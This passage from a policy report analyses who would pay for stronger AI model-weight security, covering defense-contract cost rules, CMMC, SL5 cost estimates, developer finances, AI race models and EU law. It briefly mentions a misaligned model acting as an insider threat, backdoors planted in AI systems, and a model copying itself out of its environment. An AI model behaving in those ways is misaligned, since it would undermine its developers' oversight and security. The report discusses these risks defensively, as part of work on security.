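Congress sometimes pays companies for reasons other than hardship, however. In 2022 it appropriated $39 billion in incentives for semiconductor manufacturing because it wanted the factories in the United States, and some of the money went to companies as large as Intel. An AI developer seeking money for security would have a better case arguing that the country needs its model weights protected than arguing that it could not afford to protect them.

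A similar reimbursement program for AI developers would depend on how quickly Congress funded it. The first-priority carriers waited 33 months between their partial allocations and the rest. An AI developer could release several generations of models worth stealing in that time, while a phone network changes little.

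## Defense contractors and security costs charged to government contracts

A defense contractor is a private company whose main customer, the government, also writes its security rules. Federal procurement rules let the contractor charge security spending to its government contracts, though how much it recovers depends on how those contracts set the price and how much of its work is for the government. Government contracts can therefore seem like a natural way to fund security at an AI developer.

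### Allowable costs and overhead

A contractor can charge a cost to a government contract only if the cost is allowable under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The cost must be reasonable, meaning that a prudent person running a competitive business would have paid it. It must be allocable, meaning that each contract bears a share in proportion to the benefit it gets. It must also comply with the accounting rules and the contract's terms. The reasonableness test resembles the prudence review of a utility's spending, except that contracting officers and government auditors apply it.

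The pay of a guard who protects only one program's workshop is a direct cost of that program's contract. Most security protects the whole company, so its cost is indirect, or overhead. The contractor adds up its overhead, divides the total by the amount of work it does, and charges every contract at the resulting rate.

For example, if a contractor does $100 million of work a year and a new rule adds $5 million a year in security costs, its overhead rises by five cents per dollar of work. If 60 percent of the work is under cost-reimbursement contracts, on which the government pays allowable costs plus a fee, the contractor recovers $3 million directly.

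Cost reimbursement works much like a utility's formula rate. The contractor bills at an estimated overhead rate during the year and settles the difference once auditors have checked its actual costs. The contract sets an estimated total, and the government doesn't have to pay more than that. Federal law also bans fees that grow as a percentage of actual costs. Unlike a utility, which earns a return on its security equipment, a contractor therefore earns no extra profit on the equipment it buys this year. Higher costs can, however, support a larger fee in the next negotiation.

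The other $2 million falls on fixed-price contracts, where the government pays the agreed sum whatever the work costs. A contractor that agreed its price before the rule came in has to absorb the expense until it can bid again. Suppose the fixed-price contracts last four years and a quarter of them come up for renewal at the start of each year. If every competitor has the same new cost and the contractor keeps winning, it recovers the money like this:

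| Year | Security cost | Cost-reimbursement contracts pay | Renewed fixed-price contracts pay | Owners pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5m | $3m | $0.5m | $1.5m |
| 2 | $5m | $3m | $1.0m | $1.0m |
| 3 | $5m | $3m | $1.5m | $0.5m |
| 4 | $5m | $3m | $2.0m | $0 |
| Total | $20m | $12m | $5.0m | $3.0m |

A contractor whose rivals have lower security costs may not be able to raise its bids at all. If it loses $20 million of fixed-price work as a result, its $5 million of security costs is spread over $80 million of work instead of $100 million. The government then pays $3.75 million through the cost-reimbursement contracts, up from $3 million, for the same security.

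Recent policy has made direct recovery less likely. An executive order of April 30, 2026 made fixed-price contracts, or contracts that tie profit to performance, the default for federal agencies. A Defense Department memorandum of September 14 kept cost reimbursement for research and development of major systems and treated it as the exception elsewhere, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting* (2026). If the contractor in the example had 30 percent of its work under cost-reimbursement contracts, it would recover $1.5 million directly and have to recover the other $3.5 million through its bids.

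### The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

The Defense Department has tested this system on a very large number of companies. Since the end of 2017, its contracts have required firms that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, to put 110 security measures in place. Firms vouched for their own compliance. The department's inspector general found that they did not apply the measures consistently, and in 2019 the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check them. It drew about 750 comments on its first version, many about the cost, and cut the program from five levels to three:

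- Level 1 covers firms that hold only routine contract information. They check themselves against 15 basic measures every year.
- Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and the 110 measures. Every three years, a firm either assesses itself or hires an outside assessor, depending on the contract.
- Level 3 adds protection against the most capable state-backed hackers. Government assessors do the checking, free of charge.

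The Department of Defense (2025) added these levels to its contracts through a purchasing rule that took effect on November 10, 2025. Phase 1 started that day with self-assessments, and Phase 2 was to add outside assessments for Level 2 a year later. Level 3 was to follow in November 2027, and the rule was to extend to all remaining applicable contracts in November 2028, according to Mondaq's *Department of Defense Releases Long Anticipated Final Rule*.

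The department expected the program to reach more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, according to Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*. Most were small firms. BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality* reports that the department expected the program to reach 1,104 small firms in the first year and 229,818 by the fourth.

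### The department's cost estimates

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the program, includes the department's estimates of what an assessment would cost.

| Type of check | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
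| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |

Less than half of the larger firm's $117,768 goes to the assessor, who charges for 200 hours at about $260 each. Most of the rest covers the time the firm's staff spend preparing evidence and answering questions. The department estimated a higher cost for a small firm on the simplest check because it assumed that the firm would hire an outside technology provider, also at about $260 an hour.

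An outside assessment costs nearly the same for firms of any size, so it takes a much larger share of a small firm's sales. A shop with $2 million a year of defense work would spend 1.7 percent of its sales on it, while a company with $500 million would spend less than 0.01 percent. Small water systems have the same problem, but a village utility can set a rate that its customers have to pay.

These figures leave out the cost of the 110 measures themselves. The department reasoned that contractors should have paid for them by 2017, even those that had never held a defense contract. Commenters objected that the measures cost much more than the assessment. The Small Business Administration later put the cost for a small firm at $593,800 with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment, roughly six and ten times the department's figures. Most of the difference is probably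 the cost of the measures. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that his firm had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That is between the department's estimates and the Small Business Administration's.

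### Why an allowable cost may go unpaid

Small firms asked the Department of Defense for grants, tax credits, price caps or direct repayment of their assessment fees. The department replied that these requests, and the question of how companies recover the cost, were outside the scope of the rule, and that it had not changed the rules on allowable costs. It still expected to pay some of the cost through higher contract prices, and thought that losing a technological advantage to an adversary would cost more. But it wrote that handling sensitive information has a cost "that needs to be built into each organization's business model".

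Officials had earlier sounded more generous: CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, quotes an assurance that certification would be "an allowable, reimbursable cost and will not be prohibitive". Both positions are consistent with the acquisition rules, since a contractor can charge an allowable cost only if it has a contract to charge it to.

That condition favors established companies. A firm needs the required CMMC status before the department will award it a contract. A large contractor with cost-reimbursement work can include the cost of its assessment in overhead and start billing the government for it. A newcomer has to pay for its assessment before it wins a contract, and if it loses the bid, it has no government contract through which to recover the cost. Several commenters raised this objection, but the department declined to phase in the requirement for small firms.

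Many small suppliers also have no direct contract with the government. A machine shop that sells parts to a larger contractor at a fixed price can only ask that customer for a higher price. If the customer has a cost-reimbursement contract, it can accept the increase and pass it on to the government. If the customer's own price is fixed, it has a strong reason to refuse or look for another shop.

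Suppliers at the November hearing complained most about how much information the department marks as sensitive. Allison Giddens, co-owner of the Georgia manufacturer Win-Tech, said her company sends drawings to specialists for work such as heat treatment and can't remove the sensitive parts without removing details the specialists need. A specialist that can't meet the security rules may drop out of defense work. Lattie said the department's reform task force had concluded that clearer marking would do the most to reduce the number of companies paying these costs. If that is right, narrowing the security duty could help small firms more than improving how they recover its costs.

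### The suspension of outside assessments

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of its cybersecurity certification program on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due to start. Wakeman (2026) reported that self-assessments would continue without the planned outside certifications. The department cited the Small Business Administration's cost estimates, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) described the expense as a key reason for the suspension and for small contractors leaving the defense industry. The new task force asked companies how to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", a request that the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026) passed on to small firms.

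The department had planned for 135 outside assessments in the first year and 4,452 in the fourth, and had left their price to supply and demand. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products and services to the government, supported the pause and said that a shortage of assessors had driven up the price.

Under a September 3 memorandum, contracting officers were to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts as well as open solicitations. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that the department had received more than 1,100 written responses, and that over half favored a pause and some reform. Companies that dislike a rule are more likely to write in, so the responses are weak evidence of what most contractors think. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, questioned how much the program improved security,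 since an assessment shows a firm's compliance at a single point in time.

In late October the task force set out short- and medium-term steps to fix the program, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Phase 2 was still on hold at the time of the November 18 hearing.

Many defense contractors have continued their CMMC work despite the Phase 2 pause. Redspin surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026 and found that 78.2 percent were still working toward certification or already had it, while 20.3 percent had paused their spending on it. Only 23.3 percent of prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, were relaxing the requirement for their suppliers, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026). Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its figures may overstate demand. But large contractors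 have their own reasons to want their suppliers checked, and some suppliers will have to pay for an assessment that the government no longer requires.

The suspension is evidence against the idea that a security mandate becomes affordable once its cost is allowable. The department could have paid the assessors itself, as it does at Level 3, but it chose to drop the check. The 110 measures remain mandatory, although they probably cost more than the check and the department has never set aside money for them. Contractors have been required to implement them since 2017, but the inspector general's findings suggest that some have not done so fully.

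### Government contracts and AI developers' revenue

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Developers' reported revenue, by comparison, runs to tens of billions of dollars a year.

The terms also differ from a cost-reimbursement contract. The department used a type of prototype agreement that is exempt from most of the acquisition regulation, so the rules on allowable costs apply only if the parties write them in. The Pentagon described OpenAI's agreement in its notice as one for a fixed amount. If the government later buys AI as an ordinary commercial service, it will pay close to a market price and won't see the developer's overhead. The September 2026 memorandum was meant to speed up decisions to treat purchases as commercial.

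Even on generous assumptions, the government would reimburse only a small amount. Suppose a developer has $20 billion of revenue in a year, including the full $200 million from the Defense Department, and spends an illustrative $1 billion that year on security for the whole company. Suppose also that the government agrees to reimburse its share of that cost. The table shows what it would pay at several levels of government purchasing.

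| Government purchases | Other revenue | Government's share of revenue | Security cost the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2bn | $19.8bn | 1% | $10m |
| $2.2bn | $19.8bn | 10% | $100m |
| $2.2bn | $60bn | 3.5% | $35m |
| $19.8bn | $19.8bn | 50% | $500m |

The developer would have to get $990 million of the $1 billion from other sources. The contractor in the earlier example recovered 60 percent of its cost immediately because most of its business was with the government.

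### Larger purchases

The government could cover more of the security bill by buying more AI services. Its use of AI is growing, and the $200 million was for a first round of prototypes. But to pay a tenth of the bill, it would have to buy 11 times as much from each developer, and its share would shrink again if commercial sales grew faster than its purchases. It would also spend $2.2 billion to cover $100 million of security. Unless agencies need that much in AI services, paying for security directly would be far cheaper.

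The department could instead agree to pay more than its proportional share because it cares more than other customers about a foreign state stealing the model. This argument has some force, since commercial customers gain little from that protection. But the allocability test weighs against it, because a security system that protects every customer's service is a cost of serving all of them. Congress could write an exception, but the extra payment would then be a subsidy paid through a contract.

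### Security only for the models the government uses

A narrower requirement would fit the acquisition rules better. If a developer runs a separate copy of its model for the Defense Department, on separate machines with cleared staff, all of that protection is a direct cost of the contract, which the government can pay in full. In October 2026 Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the department, asked an advisory board to study how commercial AI and cloud providers get approval to work on classified networks, and whether the purchasing rules support it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

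Under CMMC, a contractor can similarly certify one closed-off part of its network, called an enclave, and keep the sensitive information there. This cuts the cost because the rest of the company stays outside the assessment. Witnesses at the November hearing wanted to go further and have suppliers work inside shared secure systems instead of building their own.

An enclave protects a drawing of a missile part because the drawing does not need to be anywhere else. But if the government uses the same AI model as everyone else, or a version adapted from it, the developer keeps other copies of the weights in the data centers that serve its commercial customers, and a foreign intelligence service would go for the least protected copy. Securing the government's copy would still be worthwhile, since it protects the questions that officials ask and makes it harder for an attacker to tamper with the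 answers. It would protect the weights only if the developer trained the model for the government alone and used it nowhere else, which would mean paying for the training as well as the security.

The government could also refuse to buy from any developer that has not secured every copy of its model weights. CMMC was meant to work this way. A machine shop that depends on defense orders has little choice but to comply, while an AI developer with 1 percent of its revenue at stake can more easily decline. If company-wide security cost $1 billion a year and the agreement brought in at most $200 million, the developer would lose money by complying for that agreement alone. It might comply anyway if other customers took the government's approval as a sign of quality, or if it expected much larger orders later. Otherwise, the developers most willing to give up the business would be those furthest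 from meeting the standard, and their weights would be the easiest to steal.

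## What stronger security would cost AI developers and who would bear it

If government contracts cover about 1 percent of a frontier AI developer's security costs, the rest must come from its other customers or its investors. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what SL5 would cost a whole company, but a draft standard shows where the money would go.

### What the draft SL5 standard requires

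In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, which includes security engineers from frontier developers, released a preliminary version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). This version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with state backing and a budget of up to $1 billion.

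A developer at SL5 would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. It would keep the weights there in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility, with hardware that limits how much data can leave. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who had taken over the whole enclave would need almost three years to send them out. The limit only works if the weights are much larger than the results the developer needs to send out.

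The same limit would force the developer to move anything larger between sites on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centers. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because every program there would first need testing and a cryptographic signature, but they could experiment more freely on the rest of the closed network.

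The buildings would follow a version of the rules for rooms where American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling would have to form an unbroken barrier with shielding against radio signals, and wireless devices would be banned inside. Racks holding the weights would need further shielding that cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion.

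The draft sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level could enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times, which would take about ten employees if each works 1,800 hours a year. Those closest to the weights would have to accept interviews with their references, intensive monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a private company may still be unable to vet people well enough without the government's help.

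Developers cannot yet buy some of this protection. The chips would have to hide their memory from the computer that hosts them, encrypt their links to other chips and resist physical tampering. Designers must build in these features before a chip is manufactured, so developers have to request them years ahead. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not try to stop physical attacks. There is also no reliable way to detect hidden attacks in training data from outside sources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also expects work on hardware supply chains and facilities to take years.

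### A range of possible bills

The closest thing to a published price is an estimate by Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's study of model weights. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expected government-owned data centers at that level to cost "tens of billions", but did not separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the data centers.

A rough range for what stronger security would cost a private developer can start from the cost of computing. The research group Epoch AI estimated that an AI data center costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt to own and run, or $8.5 billion a year for a gigawatt. The table's other inputs are assumptions about how much capacity the developer secures, how much security adds to the cost of that capacity, and how many extra security staff it hires at $500,000 a year each.

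| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secured computing capacity | 100 MW | 1,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Extra cost of secure capacity | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Extra data center cost a year | $0.09bn | $2.55bn | $12.75bn |
| Extra security staff | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| Cost of those staff a year | $0.15bn | $0.45bn | $1.00bn |
| Total a year | $0.24bn | $3.00bn | $13.75bn |
| Share of $60bn in yearly revenue | 0.4% | 5% | 23% |

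The high total is almost sixty times the low one, mostly because it assumes more capacity is secured. A developer could get close to the low figure by protecting only the research on its newest model, but that would leave any copies of the model elsewhere exposed. The premium for secure capacity is the weakest guess, because nobody has built an SL5 data center to compare with an ordinary one.

The security premium should be lower for new buildings. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* says security is simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and warns that companies are building very quickly without protection against advanced state attackers. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* put the cost of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion. A 10 percent premium on a project of that size would be a one-time cost of $3.2 billion.

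### Revenue, losses and commitments in 2026

Anthropic has published more about its finances than most private AI companies because it filed a prospectus for a public share sale. It reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion for the first nine months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Interim figures are normally unaudited. OpenAI's figures are also unaudited and come from press reports, most of them based on unnamed sources.

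The table adds a quarter of the $3 billion bill, or $750 million, to each company's third-quarter results. It treats the whole sum as new spending, although both companies already spend undisclosed amounts on security.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96bn | about $10bn |
| Operating loss | $0.57bn | $13.5bn |
| Security bill as a share of revenue | 4.4% | 7.5% |
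| Operating loss with the bill added | $1.32bn | $14.25bn |

The same security cost would more than double Anthropic's operating loss but add only about 6 percent to OpenAI's. It would have taken most of the $974 million operating profit that Anthropic made in the previous quarter. The OpenAI revenue figure is from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's loss is from the Financial Times, as reported by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

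The cost of security looks smaller beside what the companies have promised to spend on computing. Anthropic's commitments totaled about $900.9 billion, including $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The $3 billion is about 4 percent of that year's commitments. OpenAI's planned computing spending grew by $256 billion between February and July, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

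Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to raise money on a scale that a utility could not. Anthropic's planned share sale could bring in up to about $64.4 billion. OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, according to Tom's Hardware. But it was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It had also reportedly raised only about $15 billion of the $20 billion it was seeking. Its plans assume that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027 (CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). If revenue falls short, security will have to compete with computing for the remaining cash, and customers would find a cut to security much harder to notice.

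### The cost in time

Delay may be the largest burden SL5 places on AI developers. Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing information among small groups of staff, as secret government programs do, would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for them. She argued that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not American citizens, and that leading engineers do not want to move to remote secure sites.

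The draft standard might also delay sales. Its closed network has no publicly accessible parts, so a developer could not offer a model on it to the public in the usual way. Thiergart asked whether a developer could keep running its models for users at all under SL5. Developers would decide which models need this protection and could keep selling less capable ones, but they would have to hold back their best model or take it out of the protected network.

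Anthropic's run-rate revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, rose from about $71 billion at the end of September 2026 to $81 billion a month later. If that pace continued and SL5 delayed the growth by one month, Anthropic would take in about $10 billion less over the following year. Even if half of that revenue would have gone on serving customers, the company would lose $5 billion, more than the $3 billion spent on the security itself. This estimate is on the high side, because sales also depend on computing capacity and marketing, not only on new models.

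Construction delays also cost money. In the model behind the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life. At that rate, a three-month delay to a gigawatt of capacity would cost at least $1.25 billion. The think tank was studying delays from permits and grid connections, but a shielded building that opened late would also lose revenue.

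Responding to an intruder can also stop the work. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack. At Epoch AI's rate, leaving a gigawatt of computing capacity idle for a week wastes about $163 million, so a manager has a strong reason to keep a training run going while the security team investigates.

Utility regulation offers little guidance on compensating AI developers for product delays. A utility's revenue requirement does not cover losses from bringing a product to market late, and the FCC refused to reimburse phone carriers for lost revenue. A law that copied either system could pay in full for an AI developer's guards and shielded racks without covering its larger loss from delayed products.

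Preparing for SL5 would delay developers much less than operating under it. Nevo recommends developing the tools first and deciding later whether to use them, which need not slow AI development. The task force's six-month switch has the same purpose. The delays would come when a developer turned on the full system, probably just when its models had become most valuable.

Greater automation might reduce the delay. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. AI agents can work inside a closed network without getting a clearance or relocating, and the draft allows them to run experiments there. But the task force also regards a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, so the agents would need monitoring too. Safety research could suffer more than product work, because much of it involves many people running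 unusual experiments on the newest models.

### Why a developer might spend too little

Nevo argues that the market will not produce enough security, partly because the developer suffers only a fraction of the harm from an attack. If a foreign government hides a backdoor in an AI system for use in a war, the developer's profits do not change in peacetime.

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a security program costs $3 billion a year and lowers the chance of a theft that year by five percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion. The program is then worth $500 million a year to the developer and $5 billion to society as a whole, so the developer would not buy it even though the total benefit exceeds the cost.

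Nevo's second reason is competition. The $3 billion a developer spends on security would otherwise pay for about 350 megawatts of computing for a year. A rival that doesn't spend as much on security can use the money it saves to train a better model or cut its prices. A company might therefore refuse to go first even if it wants strong security across the industry.

As evidence, Nevo pointed out that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no concrete commitments for comparable models. The evidence has since become somewhat more mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Public pledges are also a poor measure of a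 company's defenses, because companies have good reason to keep their defenses secret.

The argument on the other side rests on the value of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says theft endangers developers' own businesses as well as national competitiveness, since a thief could erase what may be years of technological advantage. In the example above, the program pays for itself if a theft would cost the developer $60 billion, which is 6 percent of the roughly $1 trillion valuation Anthropic was seeking. A theft that let a competitor match its best model might well cost more.

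How much a developer would lose if its model were stolen depends on the thief. A competitor would use the model to win customers, but an intelligence service that kept it secret might cause the developer no visible loss. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of model weight theft, so investors have no past losses from which to estimate future ones. Some thefts may also have gone undetected.

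Developers' incentive to protect their models could strengthen as AI takes over more AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's economic value to come increasingly from research inside the company, more than from sales to customers. Such a company would lose its main asset if a rival copied the model. Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft, which suggests that their companies at least want the option of SL5, although contributing did not commit them to adopting it.

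### What models of an AI race predict

Economists have modeled the competitive pressure that Nevo describes, but for accidents and speed rather than theft. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, asked when cheaper computing makes competing developers safer. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of the developers' total performance. If any developer causes a disaster, nobody wins the prize and everyone suffers a loss.

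Two equations describe what the computing power buys:

> Performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β
>
> Safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

θ (theta) measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer doubles its computing for both safety and performance. Safety improves by 19 percent if θ is 0.5, stays the same if θ is 1, and falls by 29 percent if θ is 2, because the more capable system is so much harder to protect. When computing gets cheaper, identical developers buy more of it, so safety rises only if θ is below α divided by β, which is 1 in this example.

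The researchers also found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wishes. The others can no longer compete, so the favored developer can be careful without falling behind. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely by narrowing the gap between rivals or by encouraging the recipient to race harder. Helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often lowers safety.

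A subsidy for security might have the same problem. Subsidizing electricity or chips would also lower the cost of a developer's commercial work. Even a grant restricted to guards and shielding might replace money the developer had already budgeted for them, which it could then spend on training.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studied how fast three AI developers go when each chooses what share of its computing to devote to making models more capable. Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. But when a developer's speed adds to that danger, it considers only the part that would fall on itself, and arriving first improves its chance of winning the commercial prize.

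Gan set the model so that racing developers pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the model, a common rule setting the same research share for all three developers would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show how the model's parts interact and do not estimate the real risk.

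The model also separates two reasons for racing, the contest for first place and the externality of harm to others. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, by 0.083. Developers who cared only about getting the prize sooner and ignored the harm to others would accept that delay for a reduction of 0.0075 or more, so the contest has to explain why they refuse it. In the main case, ending the contest but leaving the externality would close over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest accounts for less of the gap if the externality is removed first, and its average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

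In this model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals slow down only partly. That supports Nevo's worry about going first. It also explains why Gan expects the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, which does not limit speed, to have little effect on it.

Gan's equation for arrival dates gives a way to estimate how far a developer would fall behind if security slowed its research. Treating the friction as lost research computing is an assumption, but it gives these results:

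| Research computing lost to security | Delay over an 18-month race |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months |
| 20% | 1.3 months |
| 50% | 4.1 months |

The delay is less than proportional because installed computing doubles every six months in the model, so a slower developer has more computing by the time it reaches each stage. Even the smallest delay could matter if the prize goes to whoever arrives first.

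Theft would not fit easily into either model. Gan found that if every developer published its discoveries at once, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. Read literally, that result would make leaks a good thing, because it leaves out what a hostile government might do with a stolen model, which is the main reason for wanting SL5. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a disaster harms every developer, while a theft may harm one and help another. The two models do support the narrower point that a rule binding every competitor costs each of them less than holding back alone would.

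### What customers would pay

A common rule also makes it easier to charge customers for security. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a standard model of competition in which each firm decides how much to sell and the price adjusts until customers buy it all. The paper studies companies that buy access to an AI model, and everyday errors such as bad advice, but the same equations can describe rival developers. In this model, a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise and grows when its rivals' costs rise, and both effects are stronger when their products are more alike.

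In one example, three developers sell similar but not identical services. Each unit costs $40 to supply, the first unit is worth $100 to a customer, and the model gives a price of $56.67. A security rule then adds $4 to the cost of each unit.

| Who bears the extra $4 | Their price rises by | Pass-through | Their profit | An exempt rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $1.41 | 35% | −29% | +9% |
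| Two developers | $2.15 | 54% | −21% | +19% |
| All three | $2.89 | 72% | −13% | |

Even when the rule applies to all developers, they absorb more than a quarter of the cost per unit and also sell less. The middle row represents an American law that does not apply to a foreign rival, which gains more than it would if only one American company paid.

A rule requiring developers to protect their weights would have to either ban publishing them or exempt developers that do. Thiergart suggested in 2025 that China might be releasing the weights of most of its models, and anyone with suitable computers can run such a model without paying its developer. If it does a routine job as well as a paid service, the paid service's provider has little room to raise prices. This pressure is weaker where customers need the most capable model or will not trust a foreign one with their data. A law restricting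 which models companies may use could also reduce it, but only in the country that passed the law.

The table also overstates pass-through because it is based on a cost that rises with every unit sold. A closed network for training and research is a fixed cost, which developers would pass on to customers late, if at all. A developer that used its best model only for its own research could recover the cost of protecting it only through other products that the model helped to create.

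Demand for AI services has been strong enough that customers might accept a modest price increase. By September 2026, more than 1,900 of Anthropic's customers had each spent at least $1 million over the previous year, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers wanted more at current prices, but these figures don't measure how many would leave if prices rose by 5 percent, which would add $50,000 a year for a customer spending $1 million.

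### Do developers bear the cost alone?

In the legal sense, an AI developer's investors would bear the cost of stronger security. Except under its government contracts, nobody has to reimburse the developer, so investors put up the money and get it back only if the company earns enough later.

Other companies and the Treasury would bear some of the cost. Developers rent much of their computing from companies such as Amazon and Google, so the owner of a data center might have to pay for the shielding and recover the cost in a new lease. AMD, Broadcom, Google and other investors were expected to put $26 billion into Anthropic, so the suppliers among them would share in its losses as well as its profits. A developer with taxable profits could also deduct security spending. At the 21 percent federal rate, deducting $3 billion in full would save it $630 million, while a company without profits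 would have to wait for that benefit.

A developer's size matters more than any of these. The 900 extra security staff in the middle estimate cost $450 million a year, which is 0.75 percent of revenue for a developer with $60 billion and 22.5 percent for one with $2 billion. Like a village water system, a small developer would have to cover a large cost from little revenue, but its customers could switch to another supplier. If small developers left the market, the remaining ones could recover more of their own costs by raising prices, and customers would pay more and have fewer suppliers to choose from.

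Nobody would compensate a developer for time lost to stronger security. A rule that bound all its rivals would reduce the loss, because they would all slow down together and customers could not switch to a rival's newer model. The rule would help least against a foreign competitor only a few months behind.

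## Existing laws that require AI developers to secure their models at their own expense

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on how AI developers protect their models, and none of these laws provides money for it. They seem to be only weak evidence that a mandate for SL5 could work without funding, because they require much less. Large developers could meet most of the requirements with precautions they had already announced, and none of the laws requires protection against the most capable nation-states. The federal government has the strongest reason to worry about those attackers, but by late 2026 it had set no general security standard for developers.

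### The European duty of "adequate" protection

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm across a whole society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to give the model and its physical infrastructure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $60 billion of revenue, the maximum fine is $1.8 billion.

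The law doesn't specify how much protection is adequate. Developers can consult the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary guidance, but according to the European Commission (2025), developers who sign it can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the Act's rules on systemic risk.

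A developer that signs the Code sets its own "Security Goal", a statement of which attackers its defenses should stop. The goal has to cover insiders and outside groups without state backing, along with any other attackers the developer expects. As ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, points out, the appropriate security measures then depend on the goal. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the Code's measures against insiders:

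- background checks on anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage them
- training in how to recognize and report insider threats
- isolated test environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
- checks for tampering with the training data

Signatories also have to arrange regular outside reviews of their security.

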